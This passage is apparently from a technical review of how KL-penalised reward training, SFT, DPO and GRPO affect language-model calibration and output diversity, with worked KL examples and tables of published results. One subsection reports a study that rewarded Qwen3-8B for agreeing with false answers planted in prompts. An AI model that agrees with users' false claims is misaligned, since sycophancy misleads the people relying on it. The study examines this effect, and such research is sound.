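Developers stop training long before it converges, and this tends to have the opposite effect. Consider an idealised algorithm, the natural policy gradient, with exact averages and very small steps. It starts from the reference model, and after training time t the policy is exactly the target for a larger regularisation strength:

β / (1 − e^(−βt))

With β = 0.1, the policy at t = 10 is the target for β = 0.16. It is closer to the reference model than the developer's chosen target is, and usually more varied and less confident. Without a KL penalty, the matching β is 1/t, so stopping early acts as a penalty. This may be one reason models trained without a KL term keep some diversity. Ordinary gradient steps behave less evenly because they also favour right answers that are already common.

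### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Much of the software for penalised training computes the gradient of the penalty incorrectly. The penalty is the average of log(π/π₀) over samples from the policy π, so it depends on the policy through both the logarithm and the choice of samples. If a programmer puts an estimate of this average into the loss, automatic differentiation differentiates only the logarithm. Tang and Munos (2025) found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers, as they report in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

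Two estimators are common. K1 is log(π/π₀), and K3 is π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π), which usually varies less between samples. Both have the right average. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried each in two places, inside the loss or subtracted from the reward:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
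| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a forward KL term | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, because the probabilities always sum to one and the average gradient of their logarithm is therefore zero. K3 in the reward is worse, because the minus sign makes the supposed penalty partly push the policy away from the reference model. GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss, which turns the intended reverse penalty into something close to a forward one. In tests with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos confirmed that the policy then settles on the forward penalty's target.

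The size of the effect depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, using K3 in the loss gave nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL as using a correct gradient. The difference was large when they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which was much further from it at the start, and K3 in the loss barely lowered the reverse KL.

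This common mistake doesn't explain why fine-tuned models are too narrow. Shah and colleagues measured lower entropy with the correct gradient than with K3 in the loss, so the mistake made the policy more varied. The correct gradient did give better accuracy, with an average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05 of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training material.

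Many programs also compute the penalty separately for each token and leave out how an early token affects the penalty on later ones. In the equation example, a solution that starts by expanding needs larger changes later, because the reference model rarely finishes it correctly. With the full penalty, which includes those later changes, the split is 80 to 20 in favour of factoring. When the gradient leaves them out, training settles close to 50 to 50, so this error also adds variety.

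### Questions that the model can't tell apart

Unlike these errors, a simple calculation shows reverse KL itself making a policy overconfident. Suppose a reference model faces many questions that look the same to it, each with two candidate answers, A and B. It gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. A is right on 60% of the questions and B on the rest, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

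Each question has its own target. At β = 0.1, a right answer's weight is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, so every target is almost certain of the right answer. The policy can't match all these targets, because it has to give the same probabilities to questions it can't tell apart. Minimising the average reverse KL to the targets gives

q(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(average reward of y/β)

The average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are therefore 1.5 × e², or 11 to 1. Minimising the average forward KL instead gives the plain average of the targets:

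| Probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target when A is right | 0.80 | 0.99997 |
| Target when B is right | 0.36 | 0.00007 |
| Forward-KL fit (average of the targets) | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Reverse-KL fit | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The reverse-KL fit at β = 0.1 gives A a probability of 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The model's calibration error, measured by answer-token probability, has risen from zero to 32 percentage points. The forward-KL fit stays calibrated at β = 0.1 and is only slightly off at β = 1.

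Reverse KL and forward KL penalise mistakes differently. At β = 0.1, reverse KL adds about 10 nats for each unit of probability on a wrong answer, whether that probability is large or small. Moving probability from B to A makes mistakes less common overall, so the fit keeps shifting probability to A until the KL penalty balances the gain. The main term in forward KL is −log q(right answer), which grows without limit as the right answer's probability approaches zero. Forecasters use the same logarithmic score because the true frequencies minimise its average.

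Here the direction of the divergence does produce overconfidence, and the family of policies is too small in the sense the theory requires, because the policy lacks information about which answer is right. A larger network would help only if it could work out or memorise the right answer. In Ma and colleagues' explanation, near-certainty spreads from training questions to similar ones, but this policy is overconfident on the training questions themselves.

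If the reference model is calibrated and gives its preferred answer a probability a, the log-odds of that answer rise by (2a − 1)/β:

| Before training, and share right | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 | Overconfidence at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 55% | 57% | 77% | 22 points |
| 60% | 65% | 92% | 32 points |
| 70% | 78% | 99% | 29 points |
| 90% | 95% | 99.996% | 10 points |

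The damage is greatest for questions where the model moderately prefers one answer. More confident answers are still more often right, so AUROC for the preferred answers stays the same while ECE rises.

The calculation assumes that the reference model is calibrated, that training reaches the best available policy and that the checker makes no mistakes. It also assumes that the model answers in a single step. A model that reasons first may find evidence that distinguishes the questions, and its confidence can change during the reasoning.

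If only the score counts, the best choice is to answer A every time, which is right on 60% of the questions. Sampling from the reverse-KL fit is right 58% of the time, and sampling from the calibrated model only 52%. This is a good reason to give the likelier answer, but it doesn't justify reading the fit's 92% probability for A as the chance that A is right. A calibrated model can also give A every time if the user always takes its most probable answer.

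Whether this counts as an inference error depends on how we define the target. If we treat all the questions as one prompt, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the target gives A a probability of 0.92, and the policy matches it exactly. A forward-KL fit to this pooled target would be just as overconfident. Switching to forward KL helps only if the training samples come from the questions' separate targets, where the right answer is already known.

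For A to make up 60% of the training set, every question must count equally, for example by contributing one right answer. If a developer instead draws the same number of answers to each question from the reference model and keeps every right one, questions on which A is right contribute more answers, so A makes up 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the training set.

### Measuring the distance from the target

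The identity J = β log Z − β D_KL(π || p\*) gives a direct way to measure inference error. Rearranged, it reads

D_KL(π || p\*) = log Z − average reward/β + D_KL(π || π₀)

Training software can record the average reward and the KL from the reference model, so only log Z is missing. With binary rewards, Z depends only on β and on how often the reference model is right.

Suppose the reference model is right half the time and β = 0.1, so log Z is 9.31. A trained policy is right 98% of the time and is 1.2 nats from the reference model. Its distance from the target is 9.31 − 9.8 + 1.2 = 0.71 nats. The target is almost always right and is only 0.69 nats from the reference model. About 0.2 nats of the policy's distance from the target therefore come from missed reward, and 0.5 come from moving further from the reference model than the target does, for example by dropping some of the right answers.

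Z is harder to estimate when rewards are graded and good outputs are rare, because a few samples dominate the average. Zhao and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many partial texts in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others. A learned function predicts how promising each partial text is, and the method weights the texts to correct for the copying. This gives a lower bound on log Z. One exact sample from the target also gives an upper bound, and both bounds converge to the true value as the number of texts grows.

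The forward KL also requires samples from the target. Rejection sampling, the accept-or-discard procedure described earlier, can supply them, but Zhao and colleagues report that it could take hundreds of thousands of attempts for stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. A researcher could also use such samples to compare how often each answer appears with how often it is right, which would check the target's calibration, and then run the same check on the trained policy.

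Zhao and colleagues measured both divergences for PPO, which minimises reverse KL, and for distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises forward KL. They used small models and three tasks: writing toxic stories, writing one-star reviews, and filling in 15 tokens before a given ending. All figures are in nats:

| Task | PPO, reverse KL | DPG, reverse KL | PPO, forward KL | DPG, forward KL |
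|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Reviews | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Filling in text | 19.37 | 13.27 | 14.07 | 4.90 |

Neither method reached its target on any task. On toxic stories, each did better on the divergence it minimises, as the theory predicts for a model family too small to contain the target. On the other two tasks, DPG did better on both divergences, so PPO had failed to find the best reverse-KL fit. PPO's results on reviews varied widely between runs, and when learning to fill in text, DPG had exact samples from the target, which PPO lacked. The experiments show a measurable gap between the trained models and their targets, but they didn't test calibration.

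A large distance doesn't prove that the optimiser failed. In the example with indistinguishable questions, the best possible policy at β = 0.1 is still 3.75 nats from the separate targets on average. More training can't reduce that figure unless the model learns to tell the questions apart.

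## How does calibration change during fine-tuning?

The example with indistinguishable questions implies that if a calibrated model trains on a reward with a small β, its confidence should rise faster than its accuracy, most of all on questions where it moderately prefers one answer. Researchers can check this prediction, though almost all the measurements come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports rarely include calibration results.

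### GPT-4 and a single temperature

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) measures calibration on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training with PPO.

These figures cover the probability of every lettered option, not just the one the model rated most likely, which makes overconfidence look milder. Suppose a model gives its top option out of four a probability of 95% and is right 60% of the time. That probability is 35 points too high, and the probabilities of the other three options are too low by a total of 35 points. The average error per option is 70/4 = 17.5 points, half the error for the top option alone.

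The variational account predicts the direction of GPT-4's change. It can't predict the size, because OpenAI published neither β nor the rewards.

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage to calibration in a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. A single temperature of 2.5, which for two options means dividing the log-odds by 2.5, largely restored calibration on three different evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct.

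The reverse-KL calculation from the previous section makes sense of the repair. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, training raises the log-odds of an answer that is right with probability a by (2a − 1)/β. At β = 1/3, a temperature of 2.5 then undoes most of the damage:

| Confidence before training, and share right | After training | After the temperature change |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
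| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 95% |

Adjusting the temperature corrects calibration almost exactly at moderate confidence but overcorrects near certainty. Results are similar for other values of β, though each requires a different temperature.

This is still weak evidence for a bias of reverse KL, because a policy can need the same correction even when it matches its target exactly. For example, if a reward model scores answers in proportion to their log-probability under the reference model, the target is the reference model at a lower temperature.

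### Llama 2 under paraphrase

When a question has two options, a temperature leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. It can't help a model that has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found such a loss when they compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version. They used 1,000 questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and drew twelve answers to each question. Their measure of uncertainty was how widely the answers differed in meaning. They call their results "calibration", but the metric is AUROC:

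| Sampling | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 answers | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Six wordings, 2 answers each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Rewording the question hardly helped the base model, but it helped the chat model enough to close about half of the gap between them. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training may cause overfitting to the wording of questions. When they measured this directly, using two wordings and six answers to each, they found a modest difference. Wording accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's answers on TriviaQA and 34% in the base model's. If wording had no effect, the figure would be about 17%.

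Narrowing could produce both results without any special sensitivity to wording. In the previous section's example at β = 0.1, training raises an answer's probability from 60% to 92%. The chance that twelve samples all give that answer then rises from 0.2% to 35%. Many doubtful questions now look as certain as easy ones, so AUROC falls.

Narrowing also magnifies small differences between wordings. If the base model gives an answer 55% under one wording and 45% under another, the same training turns these into 77% and 23%. Averaging over the two wordings still gives 50%. The variational account therefore fits these results, but any other cause of narrower answers would fit them equally well.

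### When base models are calibrated

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is informative only if the base model was calibrated, which depends on the format of the question. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. P(True) was also poorly calibrated unless the prompt contained worked examples.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain when to expect a language model's free-text answers to be calibrated. They measure the model's confidence by how many of 50 sampled answers to a question agree in meaning, and they count the model as right if its most common answer is right.

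Their argument starts from the training loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree. Lowering that share from 70% to 60% would reduce the next-token loss by

0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats

per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then conjecture that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the network must be able to estimate how its answers will divide before it writes the first token. This is easy for the capital of France and hard for a problem that takes a page of working.

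The study included more than 650 evaluations of models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

The variational account predicts the same contrast, because next-token training minimises a forward KL and training on rewards does not.

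Step-by-step reasoning changed calibration. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on mathematics because their most common answer was usually right, but only a small plurality of samples gave it. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

If a model starts out underconfident, concentrating its samples on fewer answers improves its calibration. Suppose 60% of the samples agree on an answer that is right 98% of the time, a gap of 38 points. If training raises agreement to 90%, the gap shrinks to 8 points. Under the variational account, samples should agree more after fine-tuning. Whether that raises the calibration error depends on how over- or underconfident the model was beforehand and how much its accuracy improves.

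### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the variational account gives no reason to expect it to make a model overconfident. But two studies find that SFT can harm calibration.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the effect of SFT in 216 configurations covering translation, question answering and mathematics. Calibration got worse in 112 of them and better in 104. Confidence scores based on token probabilities moved towards overconfidence, while those based on agreement among samples moved towards underconfidence. Narrowing the distribution of answers would push both kinds of score upwards, so it can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

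*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) attributes poor calibration more directly to SFT. It tuned models on general instruction data and tested them on exam questions in many languages, including Yoruba. The proposed reasons are that the test questions differ from the training data and that fine-tuning makes the network's internal representations less varied.

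This is compatible with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in training. They also compared three models from one family, based on Mistral 7B. SFT did little damage to calibration, and both the base model and the SFT model were better calibrated than a version trained further with DPO.

### Direct preference optimisation and the later stages

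The Mistral result helps show whether overconfidence comes from the training target or from minimising reverse KL. DPO has the same target as penalised reward training but doesn't minimise a reverse KL. If DPO alone can make a model overconfident, then the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL is not a necessary cause. The overconfidence may come from the shared target, or from the way DPO fails to reach it.

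Another family of models shows the damage growing from stage to stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Tülu 3 8B, which its developers built from Llama 3.1 8B, and counts wrong answers given with high confidence:

| Stage | Confident errors |
|---|---|
| Base model | About 0.28% |
| After DPO | 2.79% |
| After RLVR | 3.83% |

The paper reports that the rise begins during SFT, a stage that the variational account doesn't cover. It attributes the later increases to "unconstrained reward optimization", although DPO's loss has the KL penalty built in. A count of confident errors also doesn't measure calibration alone. If an underconfident model becomes more confident in all its answers, it will make more confident errors even though its calibration may improve.

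*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.252 on medical exam questions for a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT and DPO. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) investigates whether some of the overconfidence in such models comes from the chat format in which researchers test them.

### Three methods on the same data

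Comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of the training method and the data, because each stage uses different examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) kept the data fixed and trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with DPO, for 1,600 steps each.

The training data consisted of 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks. Four tasks require a label, such as yes or no, the topic of a news article or the letter of an option. For these, confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. The other three tasks, grade-school mathematics and TriviaQA with and without supporting documents, require free text. For these, confidence is the probability of answering "Yes" to a self-evaluation question (a form of P(True)), divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

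For the free-text tasks, SFT trained on correct answers that the model itself had written, which preserved its style of reasoning. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. DPO used β = 0.05 and paired each correct label with a random wrong one, or each correct text answer with an empty one. All three methods also trained on the self-evaluation question, using a mixture of the model's correct and wrong answers.

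Averaged over the seven tasks, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell on all seven tasks under all three methods, which contradicts the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Only the lower AUROC after DPO supports that claim.

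Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO to better accuracy. The averages support this, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. After SFT, ECE fell by 12.9 points while accuracy rose by only 3.8, so the model's confidence must have changed too. After GRPO, confidence stayed extreme. On one set of multiple-choice questions, nine tenths of the model's answers had a confidence that rounds to 100%, but only 80% of all its answers were right.

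The self-evaluations on TriviaQA without documents show what each method does to confidence. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. The five groups in the middle are the most revealing, with the share of right answers first and the average confidence second:

| Group | Start | After SFT | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24%, 0.23 | 15%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.00 | 18%, 0.00 |
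| 4 | 34%, 0.98 | 23%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.00 | 27%, 0.00 |
| 5 | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.01 | 42%, 0.29 |
| 6 | 59%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.96 | 62%, 1.00 |
| 7 | 74%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 | 79%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.00 |

After SFT, confidence rises gradually with accuracy and stays within nine points of it in all ten groups. After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost zero to almost one between accuracies of 44% and 67%. The starting model's confidence also jumped, but in the wrong place, between accuracies of 24% and 34%.

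The calculation for indistinguishable questions predicts both patterns. If the model can't tell the answers in a group apart, and a share *a* of them are right, then the right reply to the self-evaluation question is "Yes" with probability *a*. SFT minimises a forward KL to the right replies, so its optimum is a confidence of *a*. Penalised reward training changes the log-odds of "Yes" by (2*a* − 1)/β. With β = 0.001, the change is −120 at *a* = 0.44 and +340 at *a* = 0.67, so confidence should be practically zero in the first case and practically one in the second.

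This is the closest match between the theory and a measurement, but it doesn't show that reverse KL is responsible. The optimum of DPO adds log[a/(1 − a)]/β to the log-odds of "Yes". At β = 0.05, that divides the odds by about 640 when a is 0.42 and multiplies them by about 18,000 when a is 0.62. DPO therefore puts the jump near 50% too, without minimising a reverse KL. Training on reward with no penalty does the same, because the reply that is more often right always has the higher expected reward. All these objectives favour the reply that is more likely to be right far more strongly than the evidence warrants.

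The jump also makes the model underconfident about its weaker answers. On this task, the starting model was right 54% of the time, but its average confidence was 72%. After GRPO, accuracy was still 54% and average confidence had fallen to 50%. ECE was still 0.191 because large overconfidence on some answers doesn't cancel out large underconfidence on others in this measure.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about ordinary fine-tuning. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included the self-evaluation question with the correct reply. SFT therefore trained the model directly on calibration for these tasks, which a normal set of example conversations doesn't do. According to Xie and colleagues, the starting model had also been through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that SFT can restore such a model's calibration, but it doesn't measure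 how much calibration a calibrated model loses in its first round of reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during GRPO training on mathematics. They tested the model on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school competition, with eight answers per problem. To measure overconfidence alone, they used the positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

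| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | About 0.88 | Above 0.98 |
| Variance of confidence | 0.006 | About 0.001 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 |

If every bin was overconfident both times, these figures imply that accuracy rose by about five points while confidence rose by ten. The training had no KL penalty, so the variational account does not define a posterior here. The rise in confidence can be predicted from reward maximisation alone.

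Most of the error was there before this training began. PCE started at 0.312 and grew by 0.05, and every model that Ma and colleagues examined had an ECE above 0.3 on another set of competition problems. The variational account could explain such a starting error only if it came from earlier rounds of reward training.

The paper's confidence measure may also contribute. The paper defines token-based confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response. For a 500-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of 0.9997, so the curve more likely shows a per-token average. That average can be high for any fluent solution, even an incorrect one.

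A result from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) seems to contradict the claim that RLVR harms calibration. The paper trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and also tested it on other tasks:

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, after | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
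| Other tasks, before | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Other tasks, after | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

ECE on HotpotQA fell by half, but the model's confidence became less informative. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate. After training, the error rate was 38.3% and both scores were 0.38, so the model was close to certain about every answer. Its AUROC was 0.51, which means its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. ECE fell only because accuracy rose by 45 points. On the other tasks, where accuracy rose by only three points, ECE didn't change.

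The variational account predicts higher accuracy and greater certainty in the answers themselves. It doesn't predict how expected calibration error (ECE) will change, which depends on how much the model had left to learn and how confident it was before fine-tuning.

### A reward for agreeing with false claims

Training on a harmful reward does not necessarily cause a measurable loss of calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was 1 for agreement, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradiction, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. The KL coefficient was 0.1.

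On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE), computed from the probabilities of the lettered options, rose from 0.097 to 0.103. This change could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't support the "collapse" in its title. A control model trained with SFT on correct answers to trivia questions had an ECE of 0.099.

The target in this experiment is extreme. Agreeing earns 2 points more than contradicting, and dividing this difference by a β of 0.1 gives 20, so the target multiplies the odds of agreement by e^20, or about 485 million. The trained model probably came nowhere near it. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo suggests that earlier instruction tuning made it resistant and that longer training might have a larger effect. The MMLU test also contained no planted answers, so even a policy that always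 agreed with them in training might have kept its calibration on that test.

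## How much diversity is lost, and does changing the divergence restore it?

Reward training can make a model's answers less varied as well as more confident. If this happens because minimizing reverse KL fits some peaks of the target distribution and misses others, training with a different divergence should restore the variety. Researchers have tried several such methods since 2025, but most change more than the divergence. The losses of diversity these methods were meant to repair also differ greatly in size.

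### The size of the loss

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* and found that a model's outputs are less diverse after RLHF than after SFT.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with RLVR with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few samples per question, but the base models had a higher pass@k when k was large. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote, as the target for binary rewards predicts, because it only filters wrong answers out of the reference model's output. The target doesn't predict that the base models will overtake the trained ones when k is large.

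Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, give figures for two models that write database queries. They trained both with GRPO on Bird, a set of questions about databases, and also tested them on Spider, a similar set that they left out of training:

| Model and test | One answer, before | One answer, after | Pass@16, before | Pass@16, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bird | 42.4% | 58.5% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
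| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 71.0% | 73.0% | 93.2% | 80.6% |
| OmniSQL 32B, Bird | 65.0% | 69.4% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| OmniSQL 32B, Spider | 85.0% | 84.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

The smaller model lost 7 points of pass@16 on Bird and 13 on Spider. The larger model, already specialised in database queries, lost about one point on each.

In other experiments, pass@k rose. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO, its average pass@k over seven test sets (with k between 8 and 64) rose from 65.4% to 67.7%, although pass@k fell by about seven points on each of the two AIME competitions. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *FlowRL* that pass@16 on programming problems rose from 49.5% to 52.3% after GRPO. In the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO hardly changed the number of distinct answers.

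Even where pass@k falls on new questions, training may have found the best policy available to it. The earlier example with indistinguishable questions shows why. Answer A is right on 60% of the questions and answer B on the rest, and the reference model gives the two answers those same probabilities. The reverse-KL fit at β = 0.1 raises A to 92%. The chance of at least one right answer then changes as follows:

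| Samples per question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 58% |
| 4 | 93% | 72% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 90% |

The trained model does better with one sample and worse with several, because it now rarely gives B on the questions where B is right. If it were trained to maximise reward with no KL term, it would always answer A and solve 60% of the questions at any k. A crossover like the one Yue and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a reverse-KL fit, but it doesn't show that reverse KL is the cause.

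### Entropy falls early

The policy's entropy usually falls from the start of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's next-token entropy fell steadily from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If these figures are averages in nats, the entropy of a 100-token text fell from that of about 150 million equally likely texts to that of about 1,100. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the same pattern for PPO and GRPO in general, where entropy drops early and then declines further towards zero. It cites Cui and colleagues (2025), who link the decline to a loss of exploration.

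*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on this decline: the clipping threshold, the reuse of answers from an older version of the policy, and the variety of the training data. The choice of divergence is not among them. Tokens in answers that score above average cause most of the decline. The paper also reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated. Sharpening the distribution would produce both effects, as in the earlier example where training raised the probability of the most likely answer from 60% to 95%.

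Pass@k can decline more slowly than entropy. In the Llama experiment, pass@8 on Bird fell gradually under GRPO. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the trained model solved only about 85% of the problems it could solve before training.

### Does the KL penalty cause the loss or limit it?

Diversity falls even without the reverse-KL penalty that Li, Zhou and colleagues blame for the loss. They write that the penalty "actively accelerates this decay", but in their own experiment DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits it, lowered the Llama model's pass@16 on Bird from 75.0% to 69.0%. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also omits the penalty, on the grounds that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful.

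One of their comparisons isolates the penalty's effect fairly well. They trained the Llama model with DAPO, then with DAPO plus a reverse-KL penalty of weight 0.01, using the same questions and clipping limits. The penalty protected diversity on database questions, raising pass@16 from 69.0% to 71.8% on Bird and from 76.7% to 80.6% on Spider. It reduced diversity on mathematics problems, which were far from the training material, lowering the average pass@k across six problem sets from 52.6% to 48.5%.

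The penalty may not have been a reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues say they followed the standard GRPO implementation, which normally puts the K3 estimator in the loss. Shah and colleagues showed that the gradient of that term is that of a forward KL for each token.

Wang and colleagues, who trained a small transformer to find paths through a graph, explain that a penalty tends to keep equally good next steps in the same proportions as in the base model. The penalty therefore preserves diversity if the base model is capable, but it also preserves a weak model's gaps. In their experiments without a penalty, accuracy on new pairs of nodes eventually declined as the paths became less varied.

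### What another divergence can change

Both KL divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each member uses a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same output. As a penalty on moving away from the reference model, an f-divergence is

Σ π₀(y) f(π(y)/π₀(y))

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL from the policy to the reference model, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence lies between them and averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture.

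At the optimum, moving probability between outputs brings no gain, so the quantity

r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π₀(y))

is the same for every output that keeps some probability. If two outputs have equal rewards, f′ must take the same value for both. For the divergences used here, this means that the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is also the same. With binary rewards, every such penalty therefore leaves right answers in the reference model's proportions. Changing the divergence changes only how much probability the target leaves on wrong answers. If right answers nevertheless become more varied, either training was missing its target before, or the method changed something else.

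Testing the hypothesis requires keeping the target fixed while changing the divergence used to fit the model to it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) does this, as does the comparison of PPO and DPG by Zhao and colleagues. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), as described by Li, Zhou and colleagues, instead changed the target by putting other f-divergences into the penalty behind DPO.

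Three recent methods for reasoning models differ from ordinary reward training in these ways:

| Method | Target | Measure of fit | Training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPH-RL | Reference model on easy questions, reward alone on hard ones | Forward KL or JS on easy questions | The policy's own, plus stored answers from the reference model |
| FlowRL | Reference model × exp(reward/β) | Reverse KL | The policy's own |
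| DMPO | exp(reward/β) within each group of answers | Squared error | The policy's own |

None of them keeps the target and the data fixed while switching from reverse to forward KL.

### Rehearsing old answers

Before training with DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL), a method by Li, Zhou and colleagues, the reference model answers every question eight times. For Llama, a question counts as easy if at least six answers are correct. The policy then trains for reward on the hard questions, without any penalty. On the easy ones, it trains only to minimise an f-divergence from the reference model, using stored correct answers.

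With forward KL, this second part is ordinary SFT on the model's own earlier answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to experience replay, a standard method of training a network again on old data.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
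| DAPO with reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, the dataset used for reward training, forward KL did no better than the reverse-KL penalty, and neither recovered the pass@16 the model had before that training. Forward KL's large gains came on Spider and mathematics, where the other methods had made the model lose abilities it already had. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, forward KL led on mathematics tests. Its average pass@k was 54.4% against 49.6% when training Llama, and 70.4% against 68.0% when training Qwen.

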